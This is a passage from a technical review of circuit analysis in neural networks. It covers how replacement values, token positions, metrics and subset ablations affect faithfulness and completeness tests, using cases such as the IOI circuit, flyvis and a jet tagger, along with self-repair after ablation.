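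**The replacement value.** Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the prompts they draw on. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its workings are known exactly. At each position, it outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact.

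This problem had already affected a test by Conmy and colleagues, in which none of three search algorithms fully recovered the reference circuits of two such compiled models. The reference circuits were the ones needed under zero ablation, but the algorithms used or approximated resampling. Miller and colleagues switched to the circuits needed under resampling and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges. All three algorithms then recovered the circuits perfectly.

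Resampling can also push the model towards a particular wrong answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that helps Pythia-2.8B recall whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Mean-ablating the whole model gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resampling the whole model gave 0%, because the replacement always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. The circuit alone also scored 0% under resampling, but did far better under mean ablation. The original work aimed to locate where the recall happens and never claimed a full circuit, so these results don't refute it.

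**Token positions.** A circuit may specify that a head matters only at certain positions, such as the second "John". A test can ablate the head at all other positions or keep it at every position. Miller and colleagues found that a published circuit for completing argument names in Python documentation did much worse when they kept its heads only at the listed positions than when they kept them at every position. This suggests that the circuit relies on computation at positions it leaves out.

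Another way to test a circuit is denoising, which here means restoring all its clean outputs in a corrupted run. This is more lenient than ablating everything outside the circuit, because the outside components recompute their outputs from the restored ones and can still carry clean information. When their outputs are held at corrupted values, clean information can reach the answer only through the circuit.

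Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts before dividing the circuit's average by the full model's. Dividing first can give a different result. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%.

The table gives the effect of several of these settings on the IOI circuit, which scored 87% in the original test.

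| Change to the test | Effect on measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% when the test also respects token positions |
| Resample instead of inserting means | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for heads |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Compute the means from more prompts | Higher |
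| Average the percentages for individual prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts where the repeated name comes first | Higher than with the other order |

The median over 100% is a problem for the IOI circuit because a circuit that overshoots the model isn't reproducing it, and ablating edges at the specified positions is the closest test of the published claim. The higher scores also suggest that some of the connections the original test kept between the circuit's heads work against the answer.

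Averages also hide a lot of variation between prompts. On some IOI prompts, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the logit difference. A ratio that large means the full model's logit difference was close to zero, so these outliers aren't very informative. But even the middle half of the prompts spanned a range of up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore match the model on average by recovering too much of the logit difference on some prompts and too little on others. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst case as well as the average.

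Some settings have a right answer. If the circuit consists of edges at particular positions, the test should ablate edges and distinguish between positions. The best replacement value depends on the task the circuit is meant to cover, though Li and Janson's least damaging constant is another option. The 87% figure is a correct measurement for one combination of settings.

### A replacement value that gives away the answer

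Work on a very different kind of network has since confirmed that the replacement value can decide the result. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested flyvis, a recurrent network modelled on the fruit fly's visual system. Its wiring comes from a map of the fly's neurons, and its creators trained the remaining parameters to estimate motion in video. Flyvis has only 604 connections, each standing for all the contacts from one cell type to another, so Dhawan could ablate each connection separately and measure its effect exactly. The detailed experiments used ten trained versions of the network.

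Besides zeros, Dhawan tried several replacements for a connection's signal. The same-stimulus mean is the signal's average over time on the clip being tested. The held-out mean is an average from clips that show motion in other directions.

To test a set of connections, Dhawan ablated all the others and ran the network on eight clips. A clip counted as reproduced if the estimated direction of motion was within 45° of the full model's, the size of the estimate was between half and twice the full model's, and activity stayed within bounds. A set passed if it reproduced at least six clips.

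The same-stimulus mean replaces each ablated connection's signal with its average for that clip. With this replacement, a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the connection that helps most, found a passing set in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. Only 3 of those 16 sets contained a path from the light-sensitive cells to the part of the network that reads out the motion, so the retained connections in the other 13 couldn't have carried the video to the output. In those 13, the information came from the replacement values, which differ from clip to clip.

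This problem was hard to see in single ablations. For the main behaviour, about 16 of the 20 most important connections were the same whether ablation used the same-stimulus or held-out means. Presumably one replaced connection leaks very little, while 600 together leak enough to reveal the answer. The same could happen in a language model if the means came from prompts that share the correct answer. Checking that the circuit contains a path from input to output is an easy precaution, although a circuit with such a path can still benefit from a leak.

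The attribution scores need to match the replacement value as well. For zero ablation, EAP estimates the effect of removing a connection's signal. For a held-out mean, the estimate also has to account for the signal inserted in its place:

score = (estimated effect of the connection's own signal) − (estimated effect of the replacement signal)

Dhawan compared both versions with the exact effects of inserting the held-out mean. EAP's zero-ablation scores had an average rank correlation of 0.126 with these effects, compared with 0.872 for the matched scores. The mismatch mattered less at the top of the ranking. The top 20 by zero-ablation score included just under half of the true top 20, and the top 20 by matched score included about two thirds.

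*FlyHack* also shows that a faithfulness test needs an upper limit, because removing most of a network can amplify its output. In an earlier version of the test, a set passed if its output on a single clip was more than 0.8 times the full model's. Sets of two to eight connections passed, but some of their outputs were over three times too large, and the same sets reproduced at most two of the eight clips in the stricter test.

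### Exact single effects did not give a small circuit

Zero ablation does not have this leak, and it gave quite different results. Dhawan ranked the 604 connections in three ways and looked for the smallest top-k set that passed.

| Ranking | Median connections needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Exact single effect | 320 | 160–604 |
| Integrated gradients | 320 | 80–604 |
| EAP | 604 | 320–604 |

Even a ranking with no approximation error needed more than half of the network. The table lists only sizes of 80, 160, 320 and 604, so Dhawan probably tried only a few values of k, and 320 may be an overestimate. The greedy search, which was limited to 60 connections, found no passing set in any of the ten models.

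A more accurate ranking didn't produce a smaller circuit either. EAP's scores had an average rank correlation of about 0.89 with the exact zero-ablation effects, compared with about 0.70 for integrated gradients. Yet EAP typically needed every connection, while integrated gradients needed 320. How well scores match the effects of ablating components one at a time is therefore a poor guide to whether the top-ranked components will work together.

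The behaviour may depend on fewer than 320 connections. Zeroing hundreds of connections in a recurrent network may push the remaining cells far outside their normal range, and some of the 320 may be needed only to prevent that. A test with the held-out mean would help to check this, but Dhawan reports the sizes of sufficient connection sets only for zero ablation and the leaky mean.

Another of Dhawan's experiments suggests that a search adding one connection at a time can miss small sets that pass the test. The test was whether the fly's motion-detecting cells kept their preference for particular directions. A search that added whole cell types to a fixed core passed in six of the ten models, after four to nine additions. Those cell types brought in 71 to 164 connections, which Dhawan could prune to between 13 and 31 without failing the test. A search that added single connections never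 passed within 60 additions, so it missed these smaller sets.

This test had no upper limit on the strength of the response. When Dhawan required the response to stay between half and twice its normal size, only two of the six cell-type sets still passed. The small sets preserved the cells' preferred directions better than they preserved response strength.

### When the order of scores fails

Single effects can mislead in a sufficiency test because they measure a component's contribution with everything else present, while the test begins with only the few top-ranked components intact. Suppose the metric is M = a × max(b, c), where each component is 1 when intact and 0 when ablated. Ablating a lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but ablating either b or c alone changes nothing. The ranking therefore starts with a, but restoring a alone leaves the metric at 0. The metric recovers only when b or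 c is also restored, and both may rank below dozens of irrelevant components with small nonzero effects.

Something like this may have happened in the symbolic-regression transformer. Van Breda and Acar ablated each of the encoder's components separately, recorded the change in the logit, and then restored the components to a fully ablated encoder in order of effect. They call this measure direct logit attribution, but it includes effects through later components, unlike the technique of that name in the previous section.

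For the sine operator under mean ablation, restoring the first 50 components brought no improvement, and the circuit needed almost all of the encoder's roughly 117 components to pass. The paper's own search method, which evaluates whole sets of components, found passing circuits of 52 and 57 components for the same operator and ablation type, so the ranking missed smaller circuits that worked. With resampling, improvement began after fewer components were restored, but the circuits were still large.

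The pass threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as van Breda and Acar acknowledge, and a lower one would have given smaller circuits. But the curve stays flat over the first 50 components, so those components alone would fail at any reasonable threshold.

A second case, from particle physics, gives more mixed evidence. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer to recognise jets (sprays of particles) that come from top quarks. Its main layers contain 16 attention heads. They measured the circuit's performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random top-quark jet above a random jet of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5, and the full model reaches 0.979.

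To score a head, they divided its denoising effect on the logit difference (LD) by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

direct effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

They selected six heads by zero ablation, then added them one at a time in order of direct effect, with every other head set to zero. In the table, L1H3 means head 3 in layer 1, counting from 0.

| Head added | Direct effect | AUC after adding it |
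|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | +4.25 | 0.868 |
| L3H3 | +0.71 | 0.892 |
| L1H0 | −1.13 | 0.905 |
| L0H2 | −1.92 | 0.909 |
| L1H3 | −2.48 | 0.947 |
| L1H1 | −2.95 | 0.953 |

L1H3 has a strongly negative direct effect, yet adding it raised the AUC by 3.8 percentage points, far more than any of the three heads added before it. Rai and Ganguly attribute this to L1H3 acting as a relay, which is useful only when the heads that feed it are present. Both of the circuit's layer 0 heads were already present when L1H3 was added.

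The experiment doesn't establish this, although it is plausible. Rai and Ganguly tried only one order, so L1H3 might have helped just as much if they had added it second. The direct effects are also hard to interpret because the average logit difference was slightly higher on corrupted jets (0.089) than on clean ones (0.021), which makes the denominator negative (−0.068). A direct effect of −2.48 therefore means that the head raised the logit difference by about 0.17, towards "top quark". The signs stayed the same under a second type of corruption, but a negative sign here doesn't mean that a head is harmful.

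Under zero ablation, L1H3 has the second-highest score of all 16 heads, almost level with L0H1, so a ranking by ordinary single ablation would have added it second. This is good evidence against ordering heads by their direct effects in a corrupted run, but weaker evidence against single-component scores in general.

The paper's pairwise ablations don't settle whether L1H3 depends on other heads. For each of the four pairs within a single layer, the reported joint damage equals, to within rounding, the damage from removing the less important head alone. Rai and Ganguly interpret this as redundancy, but the exact match looks more like a masking error in which ablating the second head restored the first.

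Rai and Ganguly report that the six-head circuit recovers 97.3% of the full model's AUC, but random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Subtracting that baseline from both the circuit's and the full model's AUC lowers the recovery to 94.5%. The right baseline may be higher, since a simple classifier trained on the model's initial embeddings, before any attention, reached an AUC of 0.918. Measuring the AUC with all 16 heads ablated would show how much the six heads contribute.

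Circuits can also be compared with random ones of the same size. Rai and Ganguly tested 200 random sets of six heads, which had an average AUC of 0.869, about the same as L0H1 alone. Eight of them did at least as well as the chosen circuit, so the chosen six heads are clearly better than a typical set but aren't the only six that work this well. In flyvis, by contrast, Dhawan tested the cell types that biologists associate with motion detection, and random sets of the same size nearly always scored zero. The biologists' set beat all 20 random sets in 35 of 50 models but passed the test itself in only four.

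## Removing parts of a circuit: how to read subset ablations

A circuit that works alone may be only one of several that can, as the random sets of heads in the jet classifier showed. To test whether a model depends on a particular circuit, researchers remove all or part of it and leave the rest of the network intact. The result depends on which parts they remove together, because the model may work without one component only if another is still present.

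### Damage depends on the set

Write D(S) for the damage from ablating a set of components S:

D(S) = M(full) − M(full with S ablated)

For a single component a, D(a) is the single effect. For two components, D(ab) is the joint effect, and the interaction is whatever the single effects leave unexplained:

I(ab) = D(ab) − D(a) − D(b)

The table gives three constructed pairs. In each case, the metric is 2.6 in the intact model.

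| Pair | D(a) | D(b) | D(ab) | I(ab) | What the single ablations wrongly suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup (OR) | 0.2 | 0 | 2.2 | +2.0 | Neither component matters much |
| Chain (AND) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | −2.4 | The two contribute 4.8 between them, more than the whole metric |
| Additive | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 | When one is missing, the other partly makes up for it |

In the backup pair, b compensates for almost all of a's contribution once a is ablated. In the chain, a feeds b, so ablating either one does as much damage as ablating both. In the additive pair, b contributes 1.2 whether or not a is present, so the 1.4 that remains after ablating a is not a sign that b has compensated. Only the joint ablation shows this. It reduces the metric by 2.4, whereas a reduction of 1.2 with the same single effects would have pointed to a chain.

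For larger sets, the interaction of a set T is an alternating sum over its subsets U, a pattern called inclusion-exclusion:

I(T) = Σ over U ⊆ T of (−1)^(|T| − |U|) × D(U)

Here |T| is the number of components in T, and the interaction of a single component is just its single effect. For three components:

I(abc) = D(abc) − D(ab) − D(ac) − D(bc) + D(a) + D(b) + D(c)

Suppose any one of three components is enough for the behaviour. Ablating one or two of them then does no damage, so all the pairwise interactions are 0 and the whole effect is in the three-way term. Testing all 325 pairs of heads in the IOI circuit could miss an arrangement like this, and testing every triple would take another 2,600 ablations.

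A negative interaction doesn't prove that two components form a chain. If ablating either of two unrelated components lowers accuracy from 90% to 0%, ablating both can't lower it any further, so the interaction is −90 points even though neither component feeds the other. *ApproxBrain* (2026) reports interactions among three neurons in a published walking circuit, in a model wired according to a map of real neurons. One pair had a large negative interaction, but the paper doesn't call it a serial pathway because there was no independent evidence of a connection. In the same network, 24 random pairs from outside the circuit all had interactions of exactly 0, so sampling pairs at random would be a very slow way to find the ones that matter.

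Interactions would matter less if they were small or tended to cancel. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports some evidence for this from 184 pairs of MLP neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B. Across prompts, the sum of the pairwise interactions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the shortfall of the single-neuron effects. The paper concludes that the interactions are mostly noise and that ranking by single effects is a reasonable first approximation. But the test used only 16 prompts, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The test also covered only neurons with high individual importance, which excludes dormant backups.

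*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that training discourages interactions between unrelated circuits, such as one that recalls where the Eiffel Tower is and one that does arithmetic on months, because the circuits would interfere with each other. If so, many interactions should be near zero, and researchers could study small blocks of related parts rather than every possible subset. This wouldn't help much within a circuit, though, where the parts are related and may still interact.

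### Telling backups from chains

Ablating every pair of edges is rarely feasible, since the roughly 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small form about 500 million pairs. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) get some of the same information by running single interventions in both directions.

The edges into a component can be classified as inputs to an AND gate, an OR gate or an ADDER gate, which sums its inputs' contributions. The three types of gate respond differently to noising and denoising.

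| Gate | Corrupt one edge, others clean | Restore one edge, others corrupted | Search that finds all its edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Gate fails | No change | Noising |
| OR | No change | Gate works again | Denoising |
| ADDER | Partial loss | Partial recovery | Both |

The procedure runs a circuit search once with noising and once with denoising, then compares the two circuits. Edges that appear only in the noising circuit count as AND edges, those that appear only in the denoising circuit count as OR edges, and those in both count as ADDER edges.

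To check the labels, Chen, Yang and colleagues removed one or two edges into the same component on IOI prompts and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Removing two AND edges changed them about as much as removing one, as in the constructed chain, while removing two ADDER edges changed them much more than removing one. Removing one OR edge changed them little, but this is weak support for the label, because an edge is labeled OR only if the noising search did not select it.

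The labels also fit the known IOI circuit. AND gates usually had inputs from heads with different roles, which suggests that the component needs both kinds of information. OR gates had inputs almost entirely from heads with the same role, as expected of backups.

If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, many ADDER edges will appear only in the noising circuit and be mislabeled as AND. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore assume that the two circuits should have about the same number of edges. But when two circuits are the same size, the number of edges found only in one equals the number found only in the other, so this assumption also makes the numbers of AND and OR edges about equal. As a result, the method can't show whether a network relies more on backups or on chains.

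Across three tasks and circuit sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges, removing a circuit found by combining the noising and denoising searches damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. On IOI, with 5,000 edges and a search that learns a mask for every edge, pairs of combined circuits from different seeds differed by about 510 fewer edges on average than pairs of noising circuits. This fits the idea that a noising search needs only one edge from each OR gate and picks it more or less arbitrarily. Faithfulness was about the same with and without denoising, so a sufficiency test would not have revealed that the noising circuits were missing backup edges.

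### Which subsets to test

Wang and colleagues designed their completeness criterion to catch missing backups. With F for the average logit difference and K for any subset of the circuit:

incompleteness(K) = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

A circuit is complete if this quantity is small for every K. When K is empty, the quantity is the gap between the circuit and the model.

If a circuit includes a from the backup pair but leaves out b, it still matches the model's 2.6 exactly when run alone. Removing a drops the circuit to 0.4, but the full model only drops to 2.4 because it still has b. The incompleteness for K = {a} is therefore 2.0, which reveals that the circuit is missing the backup.

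Minimality uses subsets too. A component v passes if some K makes this difference large:

|F(circuit without K and v) − F(circuit without K)|

To show that b belongs in a circuit with a, one would set K = {a}. One well-chosen K is enough to show that a component belongs. Completeness, however, is a claim about every K, so testing a sample of subsets can disprove it but can't prove it. The minimality test is fairly lenient because researchers can look for the K that makes v seem most useful. Every head in the IOI circuit passed, but the weakest added only about 1% of the original logit difference.

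A full test of completeness would run both the circuit and the model on many prompts for each of the 2²⁶ subsets of the 26 heads, or about 67 million. Wang and colleagues instead tried ten random subsets, then each group of heads with the same role, and found only small gaps. They then built ten more subsets greedily, adding one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference, so the circuit is far from complete.

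Each sampling method can miss some gaps in a circuit. Suppose the circuit lacks a backup head that is active only when all three name movers are removed and all four S-inhibition heads are present. A random subset has a 1 in 128 chance of meeting this condition, so the chance that any of ten random subsets meets it is less than 8%. Removing whole roles would reveal this backup head, but not one that compensates for the loss of a mixture of heads from different roles. This may be why the greedy sets, most of which mixed roles, revealed gaps that the other methods missed.

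Greedy search can miss a gap that opens only when two heads are removed together, because adding either head alone to the removed set doesn't widen the gap. The 3.09 is therefore a lower bound on the worst gap. Greedy search is also hard to use for comparing circuits. A simpler circuit without the backup or negative name movers did clearly worse than the full circuit on random subsets and whole roles, but greedy search found gaps of similar size in both circuits.

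Another option is the Shapley value, which averages the extra damage from removing a component over every possible order of removal. For a pair:

Shapley(a) = ½ D(a) + ½ (D(ab) − D(b)) = D(a) + ½ I(ab)

In the backup pair, the Shapley value is 1.2 for a and 1.0 for b, so b no longer looks useless. But both components of the chain and both components of the additive pair also get 1.2. The Shapley value therefore detects components that single ablation misses, but it makes three very different arrangements look almost the same. In larger circuits it also dilutes effects that appear only under particular conditions. The missing backup in the IOI example would get credit in only 1 of every 280 orders, so an estimate from a few hundred random orders could easily miss it.

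### Why one number per pair can mislead

How two components interact can change when other components are missing. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, illustrate this with three-way XOR, a function that outputs 1 if an odd number of its three inputs are 1. They replace missing inputs with random values and measure the expected squared error. If any input is missing, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the error is ½. The error drops to 0 only when all three inputs are present.

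Adding any one or two inputs to an empty set has no effect, so some standard interaction scores give every pair a 0. Others, including the Shapley interaction index, spread the three-way effect over the pairs and give them values of ¼ or −¼, as if the pairs had effects of their own. Neither result correctly describes how the inputs interact.

The zeros also depend on the starting point. If all three inputs are present at the start, removing any one or more of them does damage of ½, so each pair has an interaction of −½ and looks like a chain. Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only this function and doesn't rule out useful pairwise scores in general, but it does show that a pairwise score of zero doesn't prove that components work independently.

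They propose three numbers for each component instead, based on how much the metric improves when one adds the component to different sets of others:

- Unique: the smallest improvement in any context
- Redundant: the improvement when the component is added alone, minus the smallest
- Synergistic: the largest improvement, minus the improvement when the component is added alone

For component a, these are 0.2, 2.0 and 0 in the backup pair; 0, 0 and 2.4 in the chain; and 1.2, 0 and 0 in the additive pair. A signed interaction distinguishes these pairs just as well. With more components, however, the same pair can be redundant in one context and synergistic in another, and a single number would average the two.

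Aghilar and colleagues applied this to ten heads from the IOI circuit, few enough to test all 1,024 subsets. Two name movers (heads 10.0 and 9.9) and a previous token head (4.11) had slightly negative effects alone but synergy scores of 1.02, 0.59 and 0.46. We would expect this from the circuit's structure, since none of the three is much use without other heads.

The pair scores also matched the heads' known roles. Induction and S-inhibition heads, which work in sequence, had an average synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy. Duplicate token and induction heads, which supply the same signal, had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy. Pairs of name movers had both, with a synergy of 0.272 and a redundancy of 0.165.

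These scores depend on the best and worst contexts, so they are hard to estimate for larger circuits. If we sample only some of the subsets, we may miss the worst context, and the component will then seem more uniquely useful than it is. Taking the maximum over many noisy measurements also tends to exaggerate synergy.

### Controls for damage

Even a large ablation effect should be compared with controls, because removing almost any important part of a model will hurt it. Each control below addresses a different alternative explanation for the effect.

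| Control | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|
| Random sets of the same size | Removing that many components would do similar damage anywhere |
| Sets with similar attribution scores | Any group of high-ranked components would do |
| Sets of the same type and depth | Early components feed so many others that removing them is always harmful |
| The same ablation on unrelated tasks | The model has lost a general ability |
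| A new search after the removal | The model has another route to the same behaviour |

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, by Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, includes most of these. The clean prompts should be completed with a living agent ("The victim was examined by the") and the corrupted ones with an inanimate cause ("The victim was blinded by the"). The metric is the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus that of several hundred nouns for things. Ablation replaces an edge's signal with its value on the corrupted prompt, so a faithfulness of 0 means the model behaves as if it were given the corrupted prompt.

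The team separately ablated the 20 top-scoring edges, each later block of 20 in the ranking (ranks 21 to 40, and so on up to 200), and 100 random sets of 20 edges from the same range. The table shows the faithfulness that remained after ablating the top 20, the most damaging later block, and the most damaging random set.

| Model | Top 20 removed | Worst later block | Worst random set |
|---|---|---|---|
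| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.749 |

Removing any other set of edges had a much smaller effect than removing the top 20. Random edges matched for type and layer, where such matches existed, also had little effect. This is strong evidence that the top 20 edges are unusually important, although no control could match their scores exactly, because every other edge ranks lower.

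The ablation may have found where the verb enters the network, rather than where the model works out what kind of noun should follow. In these models, the connection from the input embeddings to the first MLP was among the most important. The clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the verb, and all information about the verb enters through the embeddings, so corrupting the main edges that carry it is close to changing the verb in the prompt. The first MLP added little directly to the preference for people over things, and most of the direct contributions came from later MLPs.

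Punzo and colleagues also looked for a backup circuit. They removed the original circuit, reran the search on what was left, and found no circuit with a faithfulness above 0.0005. When they removed only the top 20 edges, the best new circuit had a faithfulness of 0.016 to 0.056, depending on the model.

These last figures are almost the same as those in the table's first column, as expected. The ablated model could already use every remaining edge, and its faithfulness was still near 0. A new search could do better only by dropping edges that work against the behaviour, so the rediscovery test adds little to the original ablation here. It would be more informative where removing a circuit did only moderate damage, since it could then identify what remained. Punzo and colleagues also note that a backup might be spread over a much larger set of edges or appear only with a different search objective.

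The study's transfer tests all involve animacy, so they don't show whether removing the 20 edges would harm unrelated abilities. Replacing signals with those from a similar prompt should preserve most general abilities. This would be easy to check by ablating the same edges in the same way on another task, such as subject–verb agreement, and comparing the damage.

### Testing published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned such comparisons into formal statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from programs. The other four were the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small, the circuit for Python documentation, and an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences (after seeing "Dursley", it completes "Durs" with "ley").

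They began with three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt is statistically unrelated to how well the full model does.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit matters more than removing an irrelevant one.

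The minimality test needs examples of irrelevant edges. To get them, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the path's edges and recorded the change. After doing this many times, they could check whether removing an edge of the original circuit had a larger effect than these changes.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
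| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data show no significant violation, so a small or noisy sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a real violation, so a failure is stronger evidence than a pass.

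In the minimality test, about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit could be removed without reducing faithfulness. These edges may still matter in the full model, because the test removes them when everything outside the circuit is already ablated. Some may also be backups for one another. In the IOI circuit, faithfulness sometimes rose as more edges were removed, which Shi and colleagues link to the negative name movers.

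Two other, more lenient tests compare the circuits with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four circuits from a trained model did more damage than removing a random set of the same number of edges from outside the circuit. When the random sets could also include edges from the circuit, this still held for all but the documentation circuit.

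Shi and colleagues then tested larger random sets. For IOI and Greater-Than, replacing every edge's signal with its value on a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only the signals on the circuit's edges. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same pattern for heads in the IOI circuit. A circuit can't contribute more than the whole model, so some of the damage must come from mixing clean and corrupted signals.

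### Reading no damage and large damage

A component can matter even when removing it does no damage. The name movers are the clearest example of how damage can be masked, since backup heads compensate for most of the loss when they are removed. Effects can also cancel. If a set contains one head that adds 1.5 to the metric and another that subtracts 1.5, ablating both may leave the metric unchanged. Ablating the two separately would reveal this. Testing a suspected backup requires ablating its partner first, as in conditional co-ablation, or fitting a regression over many random ablations. Without such tests, zero damage shows only that the component wasn't necessary under that ablation, with everything else in place.

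Conversely, large damage does not show that the removed set computes the behaviour, because removing a single necessary edge can be enough to break it. Chen, Yang and colleagues show that the smallest set whose removal does the most damage includes every edge of each OR and ADDER gate but only one edge of each AND gate. The smallest set that can do the task alone includes every edge of each AND and ADDER gate but only one edge of each OR gate. A search for maximum damage can therefore return a set that cannot do the task alone. In GPT-2 small, for example, the smallest tested set that could reproduce at least 85% of the animacy preference had 1,342 edges, not 20.

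An ablation may also do large damage because it removes something that many other behaviours need too. GPT-2 small can't do IOI without its later MLPs, but nearly everything the model does depends on those layers, so we learn little from ablating them about how it picks the right name. If the same ablation damages unrelated tasks just as badly, the removed set probably does something that many tasks rely on. If the damage is specific to the task, the set carries something the task needs, though that could be as simple as the identity of one word in the prompt.

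## Components that matter only after others are removed

The self-repair that hides the loss of the name movers can have several causes. In some cases a backup takes over, so the ablation understates how much the removed component contributed. In others nothing takes over, and the removed component contributed less than its direct effect suggested.

### The early evidence

Wang and colleagues found backup heads in one small model on one task. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output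 on other prompts, and measured the change in the logit of the model's top prediction.

McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer usually lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer after layer 18 was ablated. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct effect predicted 92% of the variance in the compensation. By that depth, however, nearly all of the compensation came from MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit and lowered it less after the ablation.

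Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still encourage it in models that use it, such as GPT-2.

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text from the models' training data, using a million tokens for most models. They defined self-repair as:

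self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have restored the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, but it was partial and irregular. For the same head, later components might restore almost nothing on one token and more than was lost on another.

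Rushing and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that the repair is only partial. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so they should still stand out even if ablation shows only a fraction of their effect. This is reasonable for ordinary text, but not for a case like IOI, where later components make up for nearly all of the lost effect.

### Three causes with different implications

| Cause | What happens after the ablation | What a small drop in the metric means |
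|---|---|---|
| Backup heads | Other heads add more to the answer | The model has another route to the answer |
| Released suppression | Components that were lowering the answer's logit lower it less | The ablated component's net contribution was small to begin with |
| Normalisation | The model scales up whatever is left in the residual stream | Part of the loss is hidden by arithmetic |

The effect of normalisation follows from dividing the stream by its spread before computing the logits. If σ is the spread before the ablation and σ′ the spread after it, and no later component changes its output, then:

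change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × (original logit) + (σ/σ′) × (change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it makes σ/σ′ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so the 2% rescaling hides more than half of the loss. On a logit difference of 3.56, the IOI average, the same rescaling would restore only about 0.07. Rescaling therefore distorts metrics based on a single large logit more.

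Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect on average. This compensation also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero ablation reduced the spread of the activations every time, mean ablation 98.75% of the time and resampling about 91% of the time.

Released suppression is easy to mistake for a backup. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3. By the definition above, this counts as 0.7 of self-repair, although no other component has replaced the head's function. The 0.3 correctly measures the head's net effect.

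Rushing and Nanda traced much of this compensation in the MLPs to a few neurons at a time. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head restored at least 10% of that head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons that compensated varied from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

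Suppression is also common in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite, and 0 unrelated). Interventions showed that a layer corrects more strongly when the previous layer's contribution is larger. We therefore expect that ablating a layer in these models would also remove part of the next layer's correction. This can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2, because GPT-2 is one of the two families without the pattern.

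### How much each cause contributes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the three causes separately on IOI. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name, added up the heads' direct contributions to the logit difference, and accounted for the rest:

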